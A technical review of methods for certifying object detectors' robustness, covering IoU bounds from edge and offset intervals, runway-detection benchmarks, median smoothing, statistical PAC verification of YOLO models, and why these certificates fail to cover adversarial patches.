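Take a true box with corners at (0, 0) and (10, 10). The predicted box matches it on three sides, and the verifier knows only that the left edge z₀ lies somewhere in [0, 2]. Interval arithmetic bounds each area separately. The predicted box is between 8 and 10 wide, so its area P and the intersection I both lie in [80, 100]. The union is 100 + P − I, which gives [80, 120], and therefore

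80/120 ≤ IoU ≤ 100/80, or 0.67 ≤ IoU ≤ 1.25.

The upper limit is impossible because IoU never exceeds 1. The lower limit is also impossible because it combines an intersection of 80, which requires z₀ = 2, with a predicted area of 100, which requires z₀ = 0. The predicted box always lies inside the true one, so the union is always 100 and the IoU is 1 − z₀/10, with a minimum of 0.8. At a threshold of 0.7, a verifier that finds this minimum can prove the box acceptable, but one that bounds the areas separately cannot.

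Removing the division of intersection I by union U, as Elboher and colleagues did with z = I − τU, doesn't help by itself. With τ = 0.7, interval arithmetic gives z ≥ 80 − 0.7 × 120 = −4, while the true minimum is 80 − 0.7 × 100 = 10.

The loss is worse when all four edges can move. If each predicted edge lies within 1 of its true position, the intersection is at least 8 × 8 = 64 and the predicted area is at most 12 × 12 = 144, so separate bounds give an IoU of at least 64/(100 + 144 − 64) ≈ 0.36. The true minimum is 0.64, which occurs when the predicted box shrinks by 1 on every side. The two methods now give different results even at the usual threshold of 0.5, which only the true minimum meets.

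### Exact limits from intervals on the edges

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, compares these two ways of bounding IoU. Its method, later named VerifIoU, first uses an existing verifier to compute an interval for each edge of the predicted box. A separate calculation then bounds the IoU over every box those intervals allow.

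Their simple scheme, Vanilla IoU, applies interval arithmetic to the areas as above. The better one, Optimal IoU, relies on how IoU changes when one edge moves and the other three stay fixed. If the left edge lies outside the true box, moving it right removes area outside the true box from the prediction, so the IoU rises. If it lies inside, moving it right shrinks the intersection, which outweighs any reduction in the union. The IoU therefore rises until the edge reaches its true position and falls afterwards. The same holds for the other three edges.

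To find the highest IoU, the program sets each edge to its true position if the interval contains it, and otherwise to the nearer end of the interval. The lowest IoU must occur with every edge at an end of its interval, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 boxes to check. If the intervals are so wide that the left edge could pass the right edge, or the bottom edge could pass the top edge, the program returns a lower limit of 0.

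"Optimal" means optimal for the four intervals, which may contain boxes that the network never produces. Suppose a network could shift a box by up to 1 horizontally and vertically without changing its size. The worst IoU would then be 81/119, or 0.68, but Optimal IoU would return 0.64 because the intervals also contain the shrunken box from the example above.

The calculation also assumes that the true box doesn't move. Rossetti (2026), in *VerifIoU*, notes that this holds for changes in brightness, contrast or noise, but not for rotating or shifting the image, which moves the object. A patch doesn't move the object, so the same IoU bounds would work for patches.

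### Certified runway boxes under very small changes

Cohen and colleagues tested a small network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers. It outputs four edge coordinates and has no anchors or competing candidate boxes. They describe a test set of 40 synthetic images from the LARD runway collection, each 256 × 256 pixels, all showing Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away.

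The tests used three kinds of image change. White noise changes each pixel by at most ε, which is the usual norm ball. Brightness adds the same number to every pixel, and contrast multiplies every pixel by the same factor. The table gives the percentage of runway boxes that each scheme certified at an IoU threshold of 0.5, using edge intervals computed with CROWN.

| Change | Size | Vanilla IoU | Optimal IoU |
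|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0004 | 25.0 | 97.2 |
| White noise | 0.0006 | 2.8 | 75.0 |
| White noise | 0.0008 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8 | 94.4 |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 38.9 | 86.1 |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1 | 66.7 |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1 | 82.5 |
| Contrast | 0.02 | 32.0 | 58.8 |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4 | 38.1 |

The two columns use the same edge intervals, so the whole difference comes from the IoU step. The extra calculation takes negligible time compared with bounding the network.

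The first step, computing the intervals, matters just as much. At a noise level of 0.0004, Optimal IoU certified 97.2% of the boxes with CROWN intervals but only 8.3% with the looser CROWN-IBP intervals. With plain IBP, it certified no boxes at any reported noise level, either on runways or on a second test set of handwritten digits.

The sample sizes are less clear than the description suggests. The noise and brightness percentages are all multiples of 1/36, which would fit if four of the 40 images were left out, perhaps because their boxes were already poor. The contrast percentages fit a sample of 97 images instead, so those rows probably describe a different set of images. Values within a row can still be compared.

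All these changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0008 is a fifth of one brightness step out of 255, less than the rounding error in an ordinary image file. A patch pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, a range 1,250 times as wide as noise of 0.0004 in either direction allows.

The lower limit on the IoU also depended on distance from the runway. Along one simulated approach, a brightness change of 0.002 lowered the limit to 0.34 for an image taken far away, while the limit fell much less for closer images. This is partly because the same error in pixels removes a larger share of a smaller box. The true boxes had areas between 70 and 706 pixels. Shrinking a square box by one pixel on each side reduces its IoU to 0.58 if its area is 70 pixels, but only to 0.86 if its area is 706 pixels.

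Cohen and colleagues also considered a complete landing system, combining their guarantee with earlier verification results for a network that locates key points on the runway. The box detector's boxes all remained stable under noise of up to 2 × 10⁻⁴, but the key-point network was verified only up to 10⁻⁸, so the guarantee for the two together is also limited to 10⁻⁸.

### From corners to anchor offsets

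Anchor-based detectors such as SSD and YOLO raise two further problems. They output offsets that a formula converts into a box, and they produce many candidate boxes that are ranked by score. The stability theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes that the same candidate always ranks first. This holds for a network with one box, but in a YOLO model a small change in the image can make a different candidate rank first.

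IoUCert (Brückner et al., March 2026) addresses both problems. The simplest approach to the first would be to apply the box formula to the offset intervals, one operation at a time, to get an interval for each of the four edges. This would lose information because the left and right edges both depend on the same centre and width.

If the offset limits for the 10 × 10 true box put the predicted centre within 0.5 of the true centre in each direction, and the predicted width and height between 9 and 11, the left edge lies between 4.5 − 5.5 = −1 and 5.5 − 4.5 = 1. The right edge lies between 9 and 11. These are the same intervals as in the earlier example, where the lowest IoU was 0.64. That minimum came from a box 8 units wide, which the width limit rules out. With the limit, the minimum is 0.81, for a 9 × 9 box inside the true one.

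Brückner and colleagues keep the limits on centre and size and rewrite them as conditions on the edges. If z₀ and z₂ are the left and right edges, c the horizontal centre and w the width, the conditions are

2c_min ≤ z₀ + z₂ ≤ 2c_max and w_min ≤ z₂ − z₀ ≤ w_max,

with a matching pair for the vertical direction. The program then looks for the lowest and highest IoU over all edges that meet these conditions.

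The conversion from offsets is exact because each of the four quantities depends on a single offset and always increases with it, so the program only has to evaluate the formula at the two ends of that offset's range. A general-purpose verifier would have to enclose the exponential and logistic functions between straight lines, and each approximation would add error. In the YOLOv3 version that Brückner and colleagues used, unlike in YOLOv2, the width is proportional to (2σ(o₂))² and so cannot exceed four times the anchor's. The conversion is still exact because this function also always increases.

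### The 169 candidate points

The minimum no longer has to occur at one of 16 corner boxes, but the search is still finite. On a graph with z₀ on one axis and z₂ on the other, the two horizontal conditions enclose a rectangle tilted by 45 degrees. The lines z₀ = g₀ and z₂ = g₂, where g₀ and g₂ are the true left and right edges, cut this rectangle into pieces.

Hold the top and bottom edges fixed. Within any one piece where the boxes overlap, the intersection and the union are both linear in z₀ and z₂. A ratio of two linear functions either rises, falls or stays constant along any straight line, so its extremes over a piece lie at the piece's corners. Three kinds of point can be such a corner:

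- the 4 corners of the tilted rectangle
- the 8 points where the lines z₀ = g₀ and z₂ = g₂ meet the lines along its four sides
- the point (g₀, g₂), where both edges are exactly right

That makes 13 points for the horizontal edges and 13 for the vertical ones, or 13 × 13 = 169 combinations. The program skips those outside the permitted region for a particular box, computes the IoU for the rest, and keeps the smallest and largest values. The number of points is the same for every network and image, so the check takes a fixed amount of computation per box. As with Optimal IoU, the bounds are the tightest possible for independent intervals, here on the offsets, but they can still reflect combinations of offsets that the network never outputs together.

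### Boxes that could score highest

IoUCert decides which boxes need an IoU bound by comparing the limits on their confidence scores. Suppose box A scores between 0.5 and 0.9, box B between 0.7 and 0.8, and box C between 0.3 and 0.65. Box B always scores at least 0.7, so C can never have the highest score, but A and B both can. IoUCert keeps every box whose upper limit is at least the largest lower limit.

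The program reports that the detector is robust if every remaining box overlaps the object enough, the score is certain to meet its threshold, and all the remaining boxes have the correct class. It reports non-robust if none of the boxes can overlap the object enough, the score can't reach its threshold, or all the boxes have the wrong class. Otherwise the result is unknown, and the program splits the problem and tries again. When too many boxes remain, it can skip the IoU calculation and split immediately.

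This procedure replaces NMS with a rule that the detector outputs only its highest-scoring box. Brückner and colleagues argue that the change loses no generality in images with one object, because post-processing never deletes the top box and keeping only that box is at least as accurate as keeping several. But if the simplified detector can be more accurate than an ordinary one, proving that it is robust does not prove that the ordinary detector is. An ordinary detector might return a correct top box and a second box where there is no runway. This is an error under their definition, which requires exactly one box, but the simplified detector would pass on the same image.

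A proof that the top-scoring box overlaps the runway well enough also shows that the detector finds the runway, because non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the top-scoring box. A non-robust result doesn't necessarily mean that the detector misses the runway, since a phantom box may have scored highest while a lower-scoring box still covers the runway.

### A better line for LeakyReLU

YOLOv3 uses LeakyReLU, max(αx, x), which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope α instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does. As with ReLU, an input with limits l < 0 < u needs a line above the function and one below it, but the lower line is α̃x, with α̃ anywhere between α and 1.

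Earlier work always set α̃ = α. Brückner and colleagues instead minimise the area between the two lines, which means setting α̃ to α if u < |l| and to 1 otherwise. With α = 0.1, l = −2 and u = 5, this reduces the area from 15.75 to 6.3.

A smaller area around one neuron usually gives a better final bound, but not always. In the earlier one-pixel network, for example, only an intermediate slope gave the true minimum. IoUCert can also start from the rule's slope and adjust it by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does for ReLU.

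### Brightness, contrast and blur

Brückner and colleagues tested four detectors on 50 images each. Three detect runways in LARD images: an SSD model with 11.3 million parameters at 128 × 128 pixels, and two YOLOv3-tiny models with 8.7 million parameters each, one at 64 × 64 and one at 128 × 128. The fourth is the competition's TinyYOLO, trained on everyday photographs. For this model, they chose images with a single object and checked the position of the top box, which is a more demanding property than the competition's condition on raw candidates.

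The experiments varied brightness and contrast and, for YOLOv3 only, added motion blur over a 5-pixel window. None used patches, or noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel. Each query had a time limit of 1,800 seconds on a desktop machine with a high-end graphics card. Each cell below gives the number of images proved robust out of 50, followed by the mean time in seconds over all 50, including those with counterexamples.

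| Detector and change | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, brightness | 40 (731) | 9 (458) | 0 (222) | 0 (6) |
| SSD, contrast | 42 (359) | 30 (886) | 14 (743) | 0 (4) |
| YOLOv2, brightness | 47 (24) | 28 (39) | 4 (10) | 0 (1) |
| YOLOv2, contrast | 50 (9) | 48 (33) | 36 (36) | 0 (2) |
| YOLOv3 at 64 × 64, brightness | 50 (20) | 50 (56) | 47 (90) | 28 (104) |
| YOLOv3 at 64 × 64, contrast | 50 (16) | 50 (39) | 49 (59) | 0 (44) |
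| YOLOv3 at 64 × 64, horizontal blur | 50 (4) | 50 (17) | 50 (32) | 45 (91) |
| YOLOv3 at 128 × 128, brightness | 50 (191) | 42 (381) | 40 (593) | 12 (304) |
| YOLOv3 at 128 × 128, contrast | 50 (168) | 43 (350) | 40 (429) | 0 (136) |
| YOLOv3 at 128 × 128, horizontal blur | 50 (11) | 50 (75) | 50 (153) | 49 (433) |

Blur at other angles gave similar results, with at least 43 of the 50 images proved robust in every test.

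Only three queries in these tests timed out, all for SSD under a brightness change of 0.5. In every other setting, each image has either a proof or a counterexample, so the lower and upper bounds on worst-case performance are equal. One counterexample for YOLOv3 lowers the IoU with the runway from 0.89 to 0.11. Verification tends to take longest at intermediate values of ε, because small changes are easy to prove harmless and very large ones quickly yield a counterexample.

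The values of ε are far larger than those in the VerifIoU tests, but each change of brightness, contrast or blur has a single strength that applies to the whole image. A patch attacker changes only the pixels inside the patch and chooses each colour value separately, so these proofs don't cover even a small patch.

The result at the largest brightness setting, 1.0, is hard to interpret. The smaller YOLOv3 model still passed on 28 images, so the network probably received values above the normal range, with the differences between pixels intact. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and the program cut them off at 1, adding 1.0 would have turned every image white. More predictably, every detector failed on every image at a contrast setting of 1.0, presumably because that setting can make the whole image uniform.

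The samples also favour the detectors. For SSD and YOLOv3, Brückner and colleagues chose 50 images that the model already handled correctly, so the counts leave out ordinary errors. For the 64 × 64 model, they cropped the pictures so that the runway was at least 10 pixels in size, which removes the distant runways on which Cohen and colleagues' network performed worst. Even without these choices, 50 images would give only a rough estimate. A result of 40 out of 50 is compatible with a rate from about 67% to 89% among similar images.

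### Tighter bounds, nearly the same running time

Brückner and colleagues also put Cohen and colleagues' bounding method into their program, which let them test how much the 169-point calculation contributes. On SSD, with a brightness change of 0.02, the new IoU intervals were at least 50% narrower on average. They report that where the older interval was wider than 0.5, the tighter bound avoided more than 95% of the branches.

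In that same test, the total number of branches over all the images fell only from 378 to 370. Across all the SSD and YOLOv2 tests, the change in branches ranged from a 14.3% reduction to a 0.3% increase, and the running time changed by no more than about 5% in either direction. One likely reason these changes are so much smaller than the 95% figure is that the 95% figure comes from bounds on all candidate boxes. Most of those boxes have no chance of the top score, so their bounds don't affect whether the program has to split again.

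Branching by itself also tightens loose IoU bounds. In the first example, the left edge's range [0, 2] can be split at 1. Bounding the areas separately then gives an IoU of at least 90/110 = 0.82 on the left half and 80/110 = 0.73 on the right half. Both exceed 0.7, so after one split the crude method can prove what it could not before. VerifIoU does no splitting, so its results depend much more on how tight the IoU bound is.

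The remaining question is whether the saved branches pay for the extra work. Let n be the number of branches with the old bounds, s the number that the new bounds avoid, c the total time per branch with the new bounds, and Δc the extra time that they add to each branch. The time saved is

s·c − n·Δc.

For YOLOv2 with a brightness change of 0.3, the new, tighter bounds avoided 6 of 1,102 branches. At about 1.8 seconds per branch, that saved 11 seconds over the 50 images. But each remaining branch took about 0.07 seconds longer, which added 73 seconds. Overall, the tighter bounds made verification slower by just over a second per image. Brückner and colleagues conclude that verification works about equally well with either kind of bound.

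### Average pooling and newer designs

The choice of pooling layer made a far larger difference. To measure the gain from replacing max pooling with average pooling, Brückner and colleagues trained a version of the 64 × 64 YOLOv3 model with each. The two versions had almost the same detection quality. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, mean average precision (a standard summary of precision and recall) was 86.59% with average pooling and 86.88% with max pooling.

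Under a brightness change of 0.3, the program proved all 50 images robust for the average-pooling model, taking 56 seconds per image on average. For the max-pooling model, it proved 15, found counterexamples for 2 and ran out of time on 33, taking 1,602 seconds per image on average. The max-pooling model's worst-case rate on these images could therefore be from 30% to 96%. Under a contrast change of 0.5, the program proved 49 images robust for the average-pooling model. It proved none for the max-pooling model and ran out of time on 49.

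A manufacturer who already uses a max-pooling detector would therefore have to retrain it to get comparable results. The loss in accuracy appears small here, but this comparison involves one network, one kind of object and small images. IoUCert also doesn't support anchor-free prediction heads or attention layers, which many current detectors use, and it handles only one object per image. With several objects, it could no longer reduce NMS to choosing the top box.

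### Two other methods from 2025

Brückner and colleagues compare their method with two other recent ones, including Nirala and Sarkar's *Towards certified object detectors* (2025), which covers runway detection with YOLO. They describe its method as branch-free IBP, which presumably means intervals without splitting. Plain IBP certified nothing on Cohen and colleagues' ordinary network, so a method of this kind probably needs a detector trained to have tight intervals. Cohen and colleagues had proposed such training as a next step, because their IoU bound takes little enough computation to use during training.

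The other method, by Chowdhury, Khandelwal and D'Souza in *Robustness verification for object detectors using set-based reachability analysis* (2025), propagates a set of images through the network. It represents the set as an ImageStar, which is a central image plus a weighted sum of other images, with linear conditions on the weights. A brightness change needs only one added image, with the same value in every pixel, while a patch at a fixed position would need one for each colour channel of each pixel it covers.

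*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) reports that the size of the input set strongly influences the performance of the ImageStar method, which it applies to large classifiers with small input sets. *NNV* (2020), which describes the verification tool that implements ImageStars, adds that convolution and average pooling are efficient, while max pooling and ReLU layers take most of the time. Replacing max pooling should therefore make this method faster.

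Brückner and colleagues describe the detectors in both 2025 works as toy models that lack the multi-scale prediction heads and anchor boxes of a full SSD or YOLO. They don't say which image changes either work tested, so their description isn't enough to treat either as evidence about patches.

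## Statistical guarantees for full-size detectors

A full-size YOLO model typically takes a 640 × 640 colour image, which has 1,228,800 input values. The cut-down YOLOv2 that Kaulen and colleagues describe takes 8,112. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) estimate that even basic bound propagation on the larger network may need more than 5,000 GB of memory, about ten times what their server had.

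They don't show the calculation, but plain interval bound propagation (IBP) can't be the cause, because it needs little more memory than running the network. CROWN-style linear bounds need one coefficient for every output-input pair. Liu and colleagues count 25,200 candidate boxes for an image of this size. Each box has 85 numbers (four for position, one confidence score and 80 class scores), so the bounds need 2.6 trillion coefficients, or about 10,500 GB at four bytes each. A verifier could compute them in batches to fit in memory, but the bounds would still loosen with depth.

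Two methods work on full-size detectors by avoiding bound propagation. Median smoothing wraps the detector in a larger system and gives a guarantee for that system. Probably-approximately-correct (PAC) verification does not modify the detector, but its guarantee covers random changes to the image, not all possible changes.

### Medians over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing, an older method for classifiers, adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label with the most votes. A small change to the image can shift the vote only so far, whatever the network computes inside. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, adapted the method to detectors. (Ping-yeh Chiang also led the earlier work on certifying classifiers against patches.)

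Averaging the box coordinates over the noisy copies gives a poor guarantee, because the bound on an average depends on the whole range of possible values. Suppose the left edge of a box can lie anywhere from 0 to 640 pixels and is at 320 in every noisy copy. With the noise and attack strength that Chiang and colleagues used, the bound on the average guarantees only that the edge stays between 48 and 592 under attack. They therefore take the median, which a few extreme values barely affect.

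Let f(x) be one number in the detector's output for an image x, such as the position of a box's left edge. Let G be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every colour value, and let h(p, x) be the p-th percentile of f(x + G). The smoothed detector returns the median, h(0.5, x). The attacker tries to move this median by adding a change δ to the image, with an L2 norm ‖δ‖₂ below ε.

Pick a threshold t, and let q be the probability that f(x + G) ≤ t. Adding δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy images, so q may fall. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, it falls most when the images with f ≤ t fill one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Only the distance along δ then matters. If the boundary lies at distance a from x, then q = Φ(a/σ), where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below s. After the shift, the probability is Φ((a − ‖δ‖₂)/σ).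 For any detector, therefore,

P[f(x + δ + G) ≤ t] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ).

Now set t to the percentile h(p₊, x), with p₊ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ). The right-hand side becomes p, so at least a share p of the attacked copies stays at or below t. The p-th percentile of the attacked image therefore can't exceed t. The same argument in the other direction gives a lower limit, and together

h(p₋, x) ≤ h(p, x + δ) ≤ h(p₊, x), with p₋ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

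Chiang and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.25 and an attack radius of ε = 0.36, which gives p₋ = 7.5% and p₊ = 92.5% for the median. If 7.5% of the noisy copies put the left edge below 98 and 7.5% put it above 103, no attack within that radius can move the median left edge outside the range from 98 to 103.

The true percentiles are unknown, so the program estimates them from 2,000 noisy copies and leaves a safety margin. The 92.5th percentile falls near the 1,850th of the 2,000 sorted values, but the program uses roughly the 1,900th to be 99.999% confident of an upper limit. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. This chance comes only from the defender's noise, and the certificate covers any δ the attacker chooses within the radius.

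Given a range for each edge of a box, the program finds the lowest intersection over union (IoU) by checking the 16 boxes formed from the ends of those ranges, as Optimal IoU does. It treats the label as a fifth coordinate and certifies the label only if its upper and lower limits agree.

### Matching boxes between copies

Computing a median requires the same quantity from every copy of the image, but a detector returns a list whose length and order can change between copies. If it finds a dog and two cars in one copy but misses the dog in the next, a program that pairs boxes by their order in the lists will compare the dog's box with a car's.

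Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by position, from top to bottom and then from left to right, and divide them into bins by label and by location on a 3 × 3 grid. They fill any empty slots with infinite values. A missing dog then disturbs only the dog bins, not the cars' coordinates. Simply sorting the boxes by score gave an average precision (AP) of 17.60% on YOLOv3, and this method raised it to 32.04%. It also raised certified AP, a guaranteed lower limit on AP under attack, from 1.24% to 4.18%.

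Before each run of the detector, a denoising network removes much of the noise. The guarantee still holds because the derivation applies to any function f, including one that begins with a denoiser. Without the denoiser, AP fell to 9.49% and certified AP to 0.44%, because the detectors had not been trained on such noisy images.

The table gives results at a radius of 0.36 on 5,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

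| Detector | Original AP | Smoothed AP | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Smoothing lowers YOLOv3's AP by about a third, even without an attack. Certified AP is low partly because it combines recall with precision, and certified precision falls quickly. Calculating certified precision requires counting every box that might appear under some attack, and this number grows with the radius. Chiang and colleagues report certified precision and recall separately for 500 images at a strict score threshold of 0.8.

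| Radius | Certified recall | Certified precision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.1% (measured) | 89.3% (measured) |
| 0.10 | 13.5% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| 0.36 | 9.1% | 28.9% |
| 0.50 | 6.8% | 15.8% |

At a radius of 0.36, the smoothed detector keeps a guarantee for more than half the objects it finds without an attack. It finds more objects with a lower score threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the best certified recall on the full test set was 16.04%, but certified precision was only 11.06%.

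An attack on the smoothed detector lowered recall by just 1.1%, which Chiang and colleagues took as a sign that their bound is loose. The small drop may also mean that the attack was weak, since it ran for only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy samples.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed detector, so a user has to run the noisy copies in operation as well as during testing. At 2,000 copies per image, a detector that takes 10 milliseconds per copy would need 20 seconds per image. *LipSSD* (2026), which studies detectors with limits on how fast their outputs can change as the input changes, describes median smoothing as attractive because it covers both boxes and classes, but difficult to deploy where speed matters.

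### A radius of 0.36 and a patch of 55

A 32 × 32 colour patch contains 3,072 values, and the attacker can change each by up to 1. The L2 norm of the change can therefore reach √3,072, or about 55, which is 154 times the certified radius of 0.36. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 already exceeds that radius. A change within the radius, spread evenly over the patch, alters each value by less than two brightness steps out of 255.

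Sampling more copies doesn't close this gap. With σ = 0.25 and 2,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about 0.63, even if the detector returns the same box for every copy. Beyond that, p₊ is so close to 1 that even the largest of the 2,000 values may fall below the true percentile too often for 99.999% confidence. The number of copies needed grows extremely fast with ε/σ. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a radius of six times σ requires about 3.9 billion copies. Stronger noise would lower the ratio, but keeping it at its present value for a radius of 55 would require a σ of about 38 times the full brightness range, which would leave nothing of the picture.

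Later work on smoothing has certified larger changes, though not on this scale. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) placed denoisers in front of classifiers, using diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It reports guarantees on ImageNet for L2 changes of up to 2, enough to turn four colour values from 0 to 1.

*COMMIT* (2024) applies median smoothing to multi-sensor systems that place a three-dimensional box around the vehicle ahead. It bounds each coordinate and then the IoU, much as Chiang and colleagues do. Its perturbation set consists of parameterized transformations, which exclude patches whose pixels can vary freely. Chiang and colleagues left patches to future work and suggested a different kind of smoothing for them, in which the network receives only part of the image at a time. That method belongs with the masking defences.

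### Error rate and confidence

Probably approximately correct (PAC) verification starts from a probability distribution over changed images. The user chooses an error rate α and a confidence 1 − β. The verifier then tries to establish, with at least that confidence ("probably"), that the detector fails on at most a share α of images from the distribution ("approximately correct").

The simplest statistical guarantee needs only repeated tests. If the true failure rate is above α, the chance that N independent random images all pass is below (1 − α)ᴺ. 688 passes without a failure are therefore enough to establish with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, because 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is just under 0.001.

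Liu and colleagues use a more general result from control theory, which lets them estimate a numerical limit from the samples. For a single unknown number, it requires

N ≥ 2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α.

With α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, this gives 1,381.6 + 2 + 1,059.7, or about 2,440 samples. Raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% would add only about 1,380 samples, because β appears only inside a logarithm. Lowering the error rate to one in a million would bring the total to more than 40 million, because α appears in the denominator.

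### From sampled outputs to a region

Liu and colleagues verify whether the final output contains at least one box with the right class and an IoU of at least τ with the object. Their method estimates which raw outputs the network produces, then checks what post-processing does to all of them.

To find the region, the program runs the detector on 30,000 randomly changed images and records vⱼ, the largest distance that output number j moves from its value on the original image. It then draws 5,000 new images and finds the smallest multiplier c for which every output number stays within c·vⱼ of its original value. If a confidence score of 0.80 moved by at most 0.04 in the first batch and c is 1.05, the region covers scores from 0.758 to 0.842.

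The second batch estimates only one number, c, so the formula for N applies however many outputs the network has. By the same theorem, estimating a separate limit for each output would take about a billion samples. The guarantee holds for any size of first batch, but a larger one gives the region a better shape.

### Checking NMS over the whole region

The second step covers non-maximum suppression (NMS), which the verifiers for small detectors left out or reduced to choosing the top box. The program looks for a candidate box i that meets two conditions for every output in the region:

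- box i has the right class, a score above the threshold and an IoU of at least τ with the object
- no badly placed box of the same class can score at least as high as box i and overlap it enough to delete it

If such a box exists, the detector finds the object for every output in the region. NMS either keeps box i or deletes it because it overlaps a higher-scoring box of the same class that NMS has kept. By the second condition, that box also fits the object. In the earlier TinyYOLO example, the attacker's box B would break this condition, because it can outscore box A and cause NMS to delete it, but misses the object at a threshold of 0.5.

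To bound the IoU, the program passes the box limits to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. It repeats the division-free test used by Elboher and colleagues with different values of τ, halving the interval each time, until it has found the lowest IoU to within 0.00001. Most candidate boxes can't affect the object, so the program discards them in advance. The NMS check then takes 4.9 seconds per object on average.

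This is a proof by optimisation, with no sampling. The guarantee is statistical because the region may leave out some of the network's outputs.

### Cutting away outputs the network never produces

The region may also contain outputs that the network never comes close to, as IBP ranges do. When the NMS check finds an output y in the region for which the object disappears, the third step estimates how close the network's real outputs come to y. If they stay far from y, the program removes a ball around y from the region and repeats the check.

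The distance to the nearest sampled output would be too optimistic, because samples in a space with so many dimensions rarely come close to any particular point, even one that the network can reach. The program therefore first measures how close random outputs come to one another compared with how widely they spread, and summarises this in a constant C. It then draws 2,000 new images, finds the smallest distance B and the largest distance A from their outputs to y, and uses the radius

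d = max{(B − C(A − B))/(1 + 2C), 0}.

With B = 10, A = 11 and C = 2, it removes a ball of radius 1.6, although no sampled output came closer than 10.

Each refinement adds to the error rate and lowers the confidence, so Liu and colleagues use only one. The method needs 37,000 samples in total, because the third step can reuse samples from the first. The final guarantee is an error rate of at most 2% with 98% confidence. If the check still fails after the refinement, the program returns "unsafe", which means only that it found no proof. It has not found an image on which the detector fails.

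### Results on eight YOLO models

Liu and colleagues tested two sizes each of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 on 100 COCO images. They changed every colour value by a random amount of up to 1/255 or 2/255. To check the certificates, they also tested each object on a million more random images. The table gives results for half the models at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

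| Detector | Noise limit | Certified, of 527 objects | Certified, but failed in the million tests | Reported time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1/255 | 360 | 2 | 108.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 2/255 | 313 | 0 | 105.0 |
| YOLOv5m | 1/255 | 345 | 5 | 43.6 |
| YOLOv5m | 2/255 | 319 | 1 | 42.8 |
| YOLOv8m | 1/255 | 370 | 4 | 50.7 |
| YOLOv8m | 2/255 | 343 | 4 | 49.6 |
| YOLO11x | 1/255 | 374 | 4 | 147.2 |
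| YOLO11x | 2/255 | 325 | 2 | 141.9 |

The few failures among certified objects are consistent with the guarantee, which allows failures on up to 2% of random images. The fourth column includes any object that failed at least once in a million tests.

These are current detectors with their original weights, max-pooling layers and post-processing, and no deterministic verifier has handled such detectors at this size. The method also works with other kinds of noise and other failures. In a small test with ten images, Liu and colleagues certified that YOLO11x would not report phantom objects under Gaussian noise or under random light and dark specks, and none of the certificates failed in later tests.

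Their claim about sample efficiency is less convincing. They compare their 37,000 samples with more than 11 million for a baseline called RCPN, which applies the control-theory result directly to the IoU of all 25,200 candidate boxes at once. But the property is a single yes-or-no question about the final output, which the simple test above can answer. For an error rate of 2% and a confidence of 98%, 194 random images without a failure are enough. One could also get a lower limit on IoU by recording the IoU of the best correct box in each final output and taking the lowest value over about 850 images.

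The region and the NMS check therefore give no stronger formal guarantee than direct testing, but they make certification stricter. The object must still be detected for every output in the region, including combinations that no sample produced. For YOLO11x at 2/255, the method failed to certify about 15% of the objects that were detected in all one million tests.

### Random failures and chosen failures

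An error rate of 2% limits how often random noise causes a failure, but an attacker needs only one image that causes a failure. Liu and colleagues' comparison with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard gradient attack, shows the difference. Under the same pixel limits, the average gap between the IoU that PGD reached and their certified limit was 0.49 for YOLO11x at 1/255.

The attack almost certainly pushes IoU below the certified limit. If the limit held for every image, this could not happen, and a large gap would mean that the limit was too low. The RCPN baseline, which takes the lowest IoU over a million random images, had a gap of 0.54, and random noise is very unlikely to do that much more damage than a gradient attack. The attack therefore appears to reach IoU values about 0.5 below the certified ones, with changes of one brightness step per colour value. Liu and colleagues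 treat a smaller gap as a sign of a more precise bound, which is reasonable if PGD approximates the true worst case, but a gap in this direction also means that their certificates don't hold against this attack.

Their theorem works for any distribution, so one could also apply it to patches by choosing random positions and random colours. A simple example shows why this wouldn't rule out an attack. Suppose a 32 × 32 patch affects the margin through

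m = 3 + 0.02 Σ sᵢ(pᵢ − ½),

where the pᵢ are the patch's 3,072 colour values and each sᵢ is either 1 or −1. If the colours are random, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The sum changes the margin by a standard deviation of only 0.32, so a failure requires a deviation of more than nine standard deviations. Fewer than one random patch in 10²⁰ would hide the object, and no feasible number of samples would reveal the problem.

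An attacker can set every colour value to whichever end of its range lowers the margin. The reductions add up, and the margin falls to 3 − 30.72, or about −27.7. Finding this patch takes a single gradient calculation. In this example, its margin is 96 standard deviations below the average. That number grows with the square root of the number of colour values, so the gap between random and chosen patches widens as patches get larger.

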